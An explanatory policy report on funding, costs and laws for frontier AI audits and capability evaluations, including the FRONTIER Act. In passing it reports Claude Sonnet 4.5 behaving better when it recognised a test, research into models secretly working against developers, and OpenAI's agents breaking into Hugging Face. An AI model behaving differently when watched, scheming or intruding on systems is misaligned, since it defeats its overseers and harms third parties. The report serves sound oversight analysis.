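# Who Should Pay for Mandatory Pre-Release AI Audits, Dangerous-Capability Evaluations and Interpretability Work

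## What the required tests are and who pays for them now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and its developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. Developers test these models for dangerous abilities before selling access to them. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states now want more than the developer's own word, and in September 2026 six large American companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors. There is no agreement on who should pay for these checks. The developer is the obvious candidate, but other proposals would draw the money from insurers, taxpayers, charitable donors or a common fund that many developers pay into. Some critics argue that release should not wait for expensive tests, whoever pays for them.

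Who pays matters because an auditor that depends on fees from the companies it audits may hesitate to fail them. The price matters too, because an expensive test can delay a useful product or keep a small firm out of the market, which also hurts people who don't pay for the test.

Laws usually define which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, because "the highest capability of its time" is not precise enough. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a legal comparison of the three statutes. Only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That growth matters much more if each model needs its own test than if each company needs one audit a year.

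### Audits, capability evaluations and interpretability

In an audit, an outside body uses information the public cannot see to check whether a developer's safety claims are true and its practices meet a standard. Suppose a developer has promised that only a small team can copy a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. An auditor would ask for the access logs, interview the security staff, perhaps try to break in, and report whether the promise holds. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, did a narrower review of a report in which Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4 carried a very low risk of sabotage. METR's staff saw material that Anthropic had left out of the public version. They agreed with the conclusion but objected to some of the reasoning.

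A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do specified harmful things, such as help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI described an early one in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken some university biology. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half used the internet and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The tasks covered the steps from planning a biological threat to releasing it, and graders scored the answers out of ten. Mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for the students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 is now obsolete, so the result is not evidence about current models, but the design shows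 that the money in a study of this kind goes to specialists, who have to write the tasks, complete them and grade the answers. Cheaper evaluations use no human participants and give the model automated tasks, such as breaking into practice computer systems.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to learn why it behaves as it does. Anthropic used it before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In safety tests, the model often wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behavior might not carry over to real use. Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns of activity that accompanied artificial-looking scenarios, suppressed those patterns, and ran the tests again. Misbehavior rose in some of them, so at least part of the good behavior depended on the model recognizing a test. The researchers could not have established this from the model's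 ordinary answers alone. Interpretability work requires the model's weights and a good deal of specialized tooling, so developers do most of the interpretability work on their frontier models themselves.

The word "testing" can obscure the difference between these kinds of work, which affects what a payer gets. A company can pass an audit by following its own safety rules, even if those rules are weak and its model is dangerous. A capability evaluation can show that the current model is harmless, but not whether the company would notice if the next one were dangerous.

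### Who tests, who chooses, who pays and who bears the cost

Arguments about payment often mix up four questions: who performs the test, who chooses the tester, who pays the bill, and who ultimately bears the cost. In OpenAI's biology study, the answers were nearly the same. OpenAI ran the study with help from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy it chose, and paid for the work.

Other arrangements divide these roles among different parties. When a government institute tests a model, public employees do the work and taxpayers fund it, although the developer may still decide whether to give them access. With a common fund, developers supply the money and a separate body picks the auditor. Company accounting usually follows the auditee-pays model, in which the company under audit pays its auditor and usually chooses it too. Auditors are often accused of going easy on their clients,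 and this may have more to do with the company choosing its auditor than with the company paying. If the auditor were drawn by lot, the company would still pay but could not reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract.

Economists use "incidence" to mean who ends up poorer because of a cost, which can be different from who pays the bill. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for an audit, then raises its subscription prices enough to bring in an extra $600,000. Its customers bear more than half the cost, even though the developer paid the whole bill. If the developer also hires one fewer engineer, the person who would have been hired bears part of the rest. A legislature can decide who tests, who chooses and who pays, but not the incidence, which depends on how prices, wages and investment adjust afterwards.

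### What binds developers

A release condition is a rule that a model may not be released until a given test has been done or passed. None of the frontier-model laws in Illinois, New York and California makes an outside auditor's approval a release condition. Their mandatory requirements mostly apply to the company and follow a set schedule, rather than being tied to the release of a particular model.

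Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, and its audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028. The requirement applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train models above the 10²⁶ threshold and, together with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), each company must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk, the protection of its model weights and its response to incidents. An independent third party audits the company's compliance with that framework every year. The public gets a redacted summary, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general get the full report.

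This audit is mandatory, but it isn't a pre-release test. A developer could release four models between audits without an auditor examining any of them. The Act does require the developer to file its own transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For large developers, the report includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment.

Legal summaries of the Act mention no clause on who pays the auditor. The Act places the duty on the developer, who will presumably have to buy the audit and so choose the auditor. OpenAI, a likely buyer, endorsed the bill, and WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic, another likely buyer, supported it and sent representatives to the signing. The resistance came from other parts of the industry. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives,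 complained that the state would be requiring private parties to make "highly subjective determinations".

Accounts conflict on whether New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which dates from December 2025, requires an outside audit. WTOP News describes a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. Mondaq calls the Illinois rule the first to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, which would rule out an earlier requirement in New York. Elsewhere, the same Mondaq comparison says the Illinois law is new because its audits are annual, which fits either reading. It is therefore safest to treat New York as requiring at most one outside audit. Neither account mentions clearance of individual models or who pays.

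California's 2025 frontier-model law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit. A newer California law, SB 1119, applies to companion chatbots instead, and is called Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) describes mandatory independent child-safety audits and yearly risk assessments. According to Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026), operators must carry out a risk assessment themselves before releasing a chatbot.

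The European Union comes closest to legally requiring tests of every frontier model. Its AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2, 2026.

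The Act leaves the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed; Meta refused. A developer that signs the safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. It must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or an early and genuine search turns up no qualified evaluator. The AI Office doesn't issue a license or any other official clearance.

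The Code contains little about funding. It makes the developer responsible for finding the evaluators, which suggests that in practice the developer pays them, but it sets no price and creates no common fund. It does shift one cost to signatories by requiring them to give independent evaluators free access to models for monitoring after release, so researchers don't have to pay usage fees.

### What companies have agreed to, or may choose

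President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The commitments are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that those controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and give the reports to an independent committee of its board.

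The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the audit clause, under which an outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is narrower than headlines about safety testing suggest, because it covers the safeguards around a model. An auditor could fulfill the clause without running any dangerous-capability evaluations of its own.

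Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), described the approach as corporate "self-policing". According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the page omits penalties, a supervising agency, auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods, and any duty to publish the results. The published clauses also do not name a payer.

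The companies filled part of that gap on December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force and accepted dates. By December 31, 2026, they are to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The word "hire" implies that each company chooses its auditor and, on any ordinary reading, pays it too, which is the simplest form of auditee-pays. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by the same day. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract on December 31.

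Under an earlier, voluntary federal scheme that the president ordered in June 2026, the government does examine frontier models before their public release. The government does this work itself, so taxpayers initially pay for it, while the developer pays to prepare access.

California's new AI laws do not require developers to undergo independent audits, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that nobody has to undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in the state. A release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also describes the framework as voluntary. The law creates a class of auditors with official standing, called independent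 verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a state agency designates as competent to assess AI risks.

SB 813 is also more explicit about payment than the other American measures. An IVO "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", but it may not accept terms that make the fee, or its size, depend on the result. This bars a company from paying for a pass, but the company can still choose its verifier and switch the next year if it disliked the findings. The criteria for independence exclude operational and management dependence on the assessed company, but not financial dependence. Instead, the verifier must ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgment, and must report each year on changes in its funding that bear on its independence. An IVO that earned most of its income from one developer would therefore have to manage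 the conflict but would not be disqualified, unless the agency sets a stricter rule in the detailed criteria.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must register with the state. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not take on work where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the agency will set annual registration fees, which go into a fund for running the scheme. Auditors will therefore pay for their own supervision, though they will presumably try to pass the fee on to their clients.

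California encourages companies to buy voluntary audits by offering them some protection in court. If somebody sues a company over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the meaning of that phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The benefit is modest relative to the price of a thorough audit, so companies have a reason to prefer the cheapest audit that a court would respect.

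Connecticut's pilot of licensed verifiers rests on a similar exchange. The state sets safety goals, and private verifiers develop technical criteria and assess volunteering companies' products against them. Fathom (2026), an organization that campaigns for this model, announced that the legislature had passed the pilot in House Bill 5222 on May 6, and that successful companies would earn a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" in litigation. Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use Of AI In Employment* (2026) interprets the related program in Senate Bill 5 as falling short of making such evidence broadly admissible. This disagreement affects how much companies will pay, since they will spend no more on voluntary verification than the seal is worth to them.

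Neither account names a payer for the Connecticut program, though Fathom describes a marketplace of verifiers, which suggests that the companies that volunteer would pay fees. Connecticut's broad AI statute, Public Act 26-15, is signed law, and Connecticut Public's *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (2026) lists protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers among the parts that took effect in October. The pilot's status is less clear. Fathom's announcement came the day after the vote on House Bill 5222, so it shows that the bill passed, but not that the governor signed it or that any verifier has begun work.

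### What is only a proposal

Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued an executive order that brought much of its timetable forward, so the criteria for IVOs are now due by May 1, 2027. He also requested recommendations, by November 16, 2026, on stronger measures, including placing IVOs on site at frontier companies, having them verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. On-site verification would change the economics considerably, since a permanent team costs money every month whether or not there is a new model to examine. The order does not require developers to adopt any of these measures.

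The Accord says it may in time make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress took that up, it would have to decide the matters that the companies are now settling by contract, and by then each signatory would already have an auditor of its own choosing.

### Who pays at present

Few rules assign the cost of testing, so whoever had a reason to pay has paid. Developers finance their own testing and, under the Accord, their own auditors. Donors support METR. Taxpayers support Britain's AI Security Institute, which worked with its American counterpart to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Private investors also fund testing companies. Irregular, which tests frontier models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors led by the venture capital firms Sequoia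 Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Investors expect a return, however, most likely from developers' fees, so their money is better understood as an advance on auditee-pays than as an alternative to it.

| Payer | Example | What the money buys | Who chooses the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The Accord's six signatories, each due to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | An assessment of the company's own controls | The developer |
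| Donor | METR | Evaluations of models and reviews of developers' safety claims | METR and the developer, by agreement |
| Government | Britain's AI Security Institute | Capability tests, some of them before release | The government, where the developer grants access |
| Investor | Irregular | The growth of a commercial testing company | Developers, as its customers |

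## What an audit or a capability evaluation costs

Developers and auditors mostly settle prices in private contracts, so public figures are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of an audit at each of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how much confidence an audit gives in its findings, not how good the company's safeguards are, so a high-level audit could still find that they are poor.

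| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can examine | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system, queried from outside, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months, at least | One or more systems in greater depth, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
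| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Every model, including its weights, and any part of the company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, plus computer hardware and unannounced visits to sites | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities but mostly trust what the company tells them about itself. They would probably notice if a model wrote working attack code in a standard test. They could miss a capability that takes skill to elicit, and they would not find a model the company had hidden from them.

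AAL-2 auditors check more for themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, read the records of past release decisions, and confirm that the model they examined is the one on sale. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company could still deliberately hide a training run.

At AAL-3, auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them and do interpretability research on its models, which requires specialists. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, auditors assume that the company may be cheating, so they test chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits, which would rule out the auditee-pays model for some of the most expensive work.

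They give their prices "with very high uncertainty" and without a breakdown. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, so their figures for those top two levels are the least reliable. Some of them work for organizations that assess AI companies, including Apollo Research and METR, so they know the work first-hand, but their employers could gain from bigger audit budgets. For now they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, so the relevant cost is $300,000 to somewhat above $1 million.

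### Specialist staff

Wages probably make up most of that bill, and one real engagement allows a rough check. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to host six people from Apollo Research for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. That equals two years of work by one person.

This estimate uses the wage of $150 an hour that METR assumed for skilled machine-learning work in a comparison of human and AI costs, as The Decoder reported. At 160 hours a month, a full-time worker would earn $288,000 a year, and the 24 person-months come to 3,840 hours, or $576,000.

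An employer also pays for payroll taxes, insurance, management and wages between contracts. If these add 50% to the wage bill, the total is $864,000, and if they double it, the total is $1.15 million. So "$1 million or more" looks about right for an AAL-2 engagement of this size, although Apollo's actual fee could be quite different.

Apollo's assignment, however, is narrower than an AAL-2 audit. Its staff will assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will limit them to agreed models and periods and will choose which employees they may talk to. A full AAL-2 audit would also cover areas such as information security and governance, which require other experts, so it would probably cost more than $1 million. The assumed wage may also be too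 low, because auditors and developers recruit from the same small pool of people.

### Computing

Computing is usually a smaller cost. Many capability evaluations now test a model as an agent that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The computing cost depends mainly on the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) capped its cyberattack tests at 50 million tokens per attempt. It paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. With a cap of 100 million tokens, the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80 and took ten hours, according to *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026). The model completed 22 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack.

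To measure how long a task a model can handle, METR gives it six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 attempts in all, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At AISI's prices, 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000 on average and at most $60,000. The attempts should take about a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and people have to check whether the model cheated, so even an automated evaluation uses a good deal of staff time.

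The pattern is similar for tests of general ability. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, at about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each, across nine models and nine sets of tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight of the leaderboard's task sets.

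Some tests cost well above the average. One pass through GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, can cost $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 including grading. Tests also need to be repeated, which raises the cost, because a single attempt is weak evidence about a model that succeeds only some of the time. Hugging Face estimates that running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

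AISI found that a model's success rate on difficult tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens it may use, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds five points, raising the success rate from 40% to 60% takes four doublings, or 16 times the budget, and a $60 attempt becomes a $960 attempt. An evaluator who stops at $60 hasn't shown that the model would fail at $960, and a determined attacker might well spend that much. The computing cost therefore depends partly on how much money and patience the evaluator assumes an attacker has.

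Falling prices will help less than one might expect, because an evaluator of frontier models has to test the newest model, which may be more expensive to run than the last. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that since 2023 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a year later an $80 test would cost about $6. But Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on one widely used index, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. Measuring what more capable models can do also takes longer and harder tasks.

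### Trials with human participants

An evaluation costs far more when it tests whether a model helps people do something dangerous in the physical world. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of their safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

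Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR (2026), which helped to run it. That is about $12,400 per participant, or $80 for each scheduled hour of a participant's laboratory time.

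Even at that price, the main result was imprecise. So few people finished in either group that the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but a small negative effect remained possible. A conclusive trial would need more participants, more time or easier tasks. Trials with teams of experts would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to score.

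However, $1.9 million is comparable to the cost of writing a good set of automated questions. METR puts the cost of two well-known biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Evaluators can reuse benchmarks on later models, but models now surpass experts on many benchmarks within months, after which a high score no longer shows whether a model is dangerous.

Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another company's model to a trial already under way costs little. METR therefore suggests perhaps two trials a year, each covering several models, funded jointly by developers or run by government institutes. At the 2025 price, two trials would cost $3.8 million a year. If six developers each ran a separate trial for every release, with three releases a year, the total would be $34 million.

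### Secure access and the developer's own staff

Some of the cost is the developer's own staff time, which doesn't appear on an auditor's invoice. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026 to test how well the company monitored its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. Three weeks of one employee's time as an escort would cost $18,000 at the same $150 an hour. Engineers also had to answer questions, and somebody had to check the findings for confidential material.

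The November agreements go further and commit OpenAI to giving Apollo and three other assessors access to unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, and the chance to talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also supplies Apollo with computing and tools. Giving assessors this access carries a risk, since the damage from a leak of model weights or training methods could far exceed any audit fee.

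Auditors and developers can reduce the risk by using locked-down computer systems that let the auditor run tests without copying the model and prevent the developer from watching. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have so far tried one such system only on small models that were not in commercial use. Building a version for frontier models would be expensive, but later audits could reuse it.

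Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate audits of individual models as high in both cost and disruption to releases, and audits of company-wide governance as low in both. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. They add that many developers already have procedures for outside model tests, which lowers the cost of the next one. Still, if a law had taxpayers or a common fund pay the auditor, the developer would have to pay for the escorts, the engineers' time and the security work, unless the law covered those too.

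### The same fee at two firms

Whether $1 million is a lot for an audit depends on the firm's revenue. A hypothetical developer that earns $50 million over three years averages about $16.7 million a year. One $1 million audit a year would cost it 6% of that, and auditing three releases a year would cost 18%, which could determine whether the firm can compete.

For a firm with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, even a $5 million audit, in the range suggested for AAL-3, costs less than 0.01% of annual revenue. For any company above the Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit costs less than 0.2% of revenue.

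### Delay

For a large developer, waiting can easily cost more than the audit. The firm with $17 billion a quarter takes in about $185 million a day, but a day's delay to a new model does not cost it $185 million. Its existing models stay on sale, and most customers keep paying for them. The loss is the extra profit that the new model would have brought in:

daily cost of delay = profit margin on the extra sales × (daily revenue with the new model − daily revenue without it)

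Suppose the new model would raise revenue by 5%, or about $9.3 million a day, and half of that would pay for the computing needed to serve customers. Each day of delay then costs about $4.6 million, and two weeks cost about $65 million. Even if the model raised revenue by only 1%, the delay would cost more than a $1 million audit by the second day.

The true figure could be lower, because some customers will buy two weeks later, or higher, because others will move to a competitor and stay there. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. If the next model arrives on its original date, a two-week delay shortens the current model's time as the newest on offer by about an eighth.

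An audit causes this loss only if the release has to wait for it, which Illinois does not require. Where release is conditional on testing, the loss depends on how much of the testing fits into the time the developer would have taken anyway. According to METR, companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. An automated evaluation of one to two weeks may fit into that time, but an eight-week laboratory trial will not. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Auditors can start on unfinished versions of a model, but the final version may behave differently.

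If the small firm's new model is its only product, a day's delay costs it nearly a day's revenue, less the cost of serving customers. Its revenue is about $46,000 a day, so if half of that goes on computing, a delay would have to last about 44 days to cost as much as a $1 million fee. A small firm therefore has more reason than a large one to prefer a cheap audit to a fast one.

A faster audit might not cost much more. If twelve assessors could do in two months what six do in four, the wage bill would still be $576,000. A large developer that was waiting to release a model would gain 60 days, worth nearly $280 million on the assumptions above. Audit work doesn't divide that neatly, and qualified people are hard to find, but the developer could pay several times the usual rate and still gain more than it spent.

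## The case for each developer paying an auditor it chooses

The usual reason for charging developers for audits is that they create the risk. Large developers can also afford a $1 million audit, but that alone wouldn't justify charging them. Economists call a cost external when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. If a factory dumps its waste into a river instead of paying to treat it, the town downstream has to pay to clean its drinking water. Because the factory's owners don't bear that cost, they dump more than they otherwise would. Under the polluter-pays principle, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 1972, the factory pays for the measures that prevent or control the pollution.

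Audits and capability evaluations are preventive measures of the same kind. If a model helped somebody release a pathogen, most of the victims would be neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. A developer that pays for its own tests has to count that cost when it decides whether to build a model that needs a lot of testing. If the state tested every model for free, developers would pay no more to check the riskiest model than the safest.

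This argument supports making the developer pay, but letting it choose the auditor needs a separate defense. A developer that pays into a common fund also covers the cost of checking its own risk.

### Why let the developer choose

One defense is that a chosen auditor gets closer access, because a developer will show its source code and training records more readily to people it knows and trusts. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on several studies before agreeing to the four-month assessment that began this autumn. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists among them a test of OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims) and work on how models behave when they know someone is watching. An assessor chosen at random would have to learn OpenAI's systems from the beginning.

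Short visits limit how well outsiders can investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. However, a developer's goodwill toward its auditor matters less if a law compels it to open its records to any auditor.

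The other defense is competition among auditors. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government decide what outcome it wants from AI regulation and license private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. A regulator that invented a faster test giving the same assurance could win customers from its rivals, so methods could improve without a new law each time. The government would check the results and withdraw the license of any regulator that fell short.

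*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy writer Dean Ball, proposes a voluntary system. A developer certified by an authorized private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This should appeal to legislators who don't want to force developers to participate, but the developers with the most to hide could stay out.

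In a statement on a federal bill, Fathom (2026), which campaigned for the Connecticut pilot, argued that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so legislators should set one public standard and let licensed verifiers compete over how to test for it. But competition encourages verifiers to give developers what they want, and a developer may prefer a quick, lenient audit to a thorough one. The scheme therefore depends on the government noticing when a verifier has become lenient.

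Supporters also point out that the arrangement needs little public money. A government laboratory has to compete with developers for specialists and usually pays less. If developers pay private auditors, the state needs only enough staff to license and supervise the auditors, though those staff must still be able to recognize a bad audit.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed American plan for such a market is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. The bill uses the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model, then divides developers by size.

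| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months, with affiliates | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Required outside check | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
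| Minimum frequency of reports | Once a year | Once a year from the auditor, every six months from the IVO |

A company has to exceed both amounts in its column. The spending test matters because a $1 million audit would be a heavy burden for a company with only $50 million in revenue over three years. The rule covers a company with so little revenue only if it also spends an average of more than $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would cost at most 0.3% of that. A very large developer spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year, so even a $5 million assessment on top of the $1 million audit would add less than 0.2% to its spending.

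The bill's main payment rules cover the yearly audit. The developer "may compensate" its auditor, but may not let the results determine whether or how much it pays. It may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. That would rule out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, or one in which the developer has invested. Since the bill doesn't define "financial interest" and expressly allows fees, an auditor could presumably earn all its income from one developer and still qualify.

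The bill leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write regulations on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. A very large developer must "retain" a licensed IVO, which implies that the developer chooses and pays it, but the section on IVOs has no clause about payment. An applicant for an IVO license must also demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". That could be difficult for a body whose customers are all AI companies, depending on how strictly the Under Secretary read the phrase.

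An IVO would have far more power than an auditor that a developer hires voluntarily. The developer would have to give it timely access to the unredacted records, systems and staff that it reasonably needs, including for models used only inside the company. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish the report and a summary, redacting them only for specified reasons such as trade secrets and security. Officials could still read the full version. Failure to grant access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

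Neither the audit nor the IVO's assessment is a release condition. The registry fee comes closer to one, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has paid the fee and filed a yearly statement about its ownership and contacts. The fee covers only the cost of running the registry, so taxpayers would presumably pay for the government to license IVOs and read their reports.

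The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence of that misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed it. A company that lost $2 billion in an AI-enabled cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO, however careless the assessment had been. The immunity probably exists because a firm earning a few million dollars a year couldn't survive a claim over the disasters the bill concerns, which injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Few firms would enter the market if they had to risk such a claim.

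There may not be enough IVOs at first, so the bill would delay the duty to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on a client. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps competitors out, and how independent they are of the AI industry.

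The bill has not become law. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By December 1, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors and would override only less strict state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

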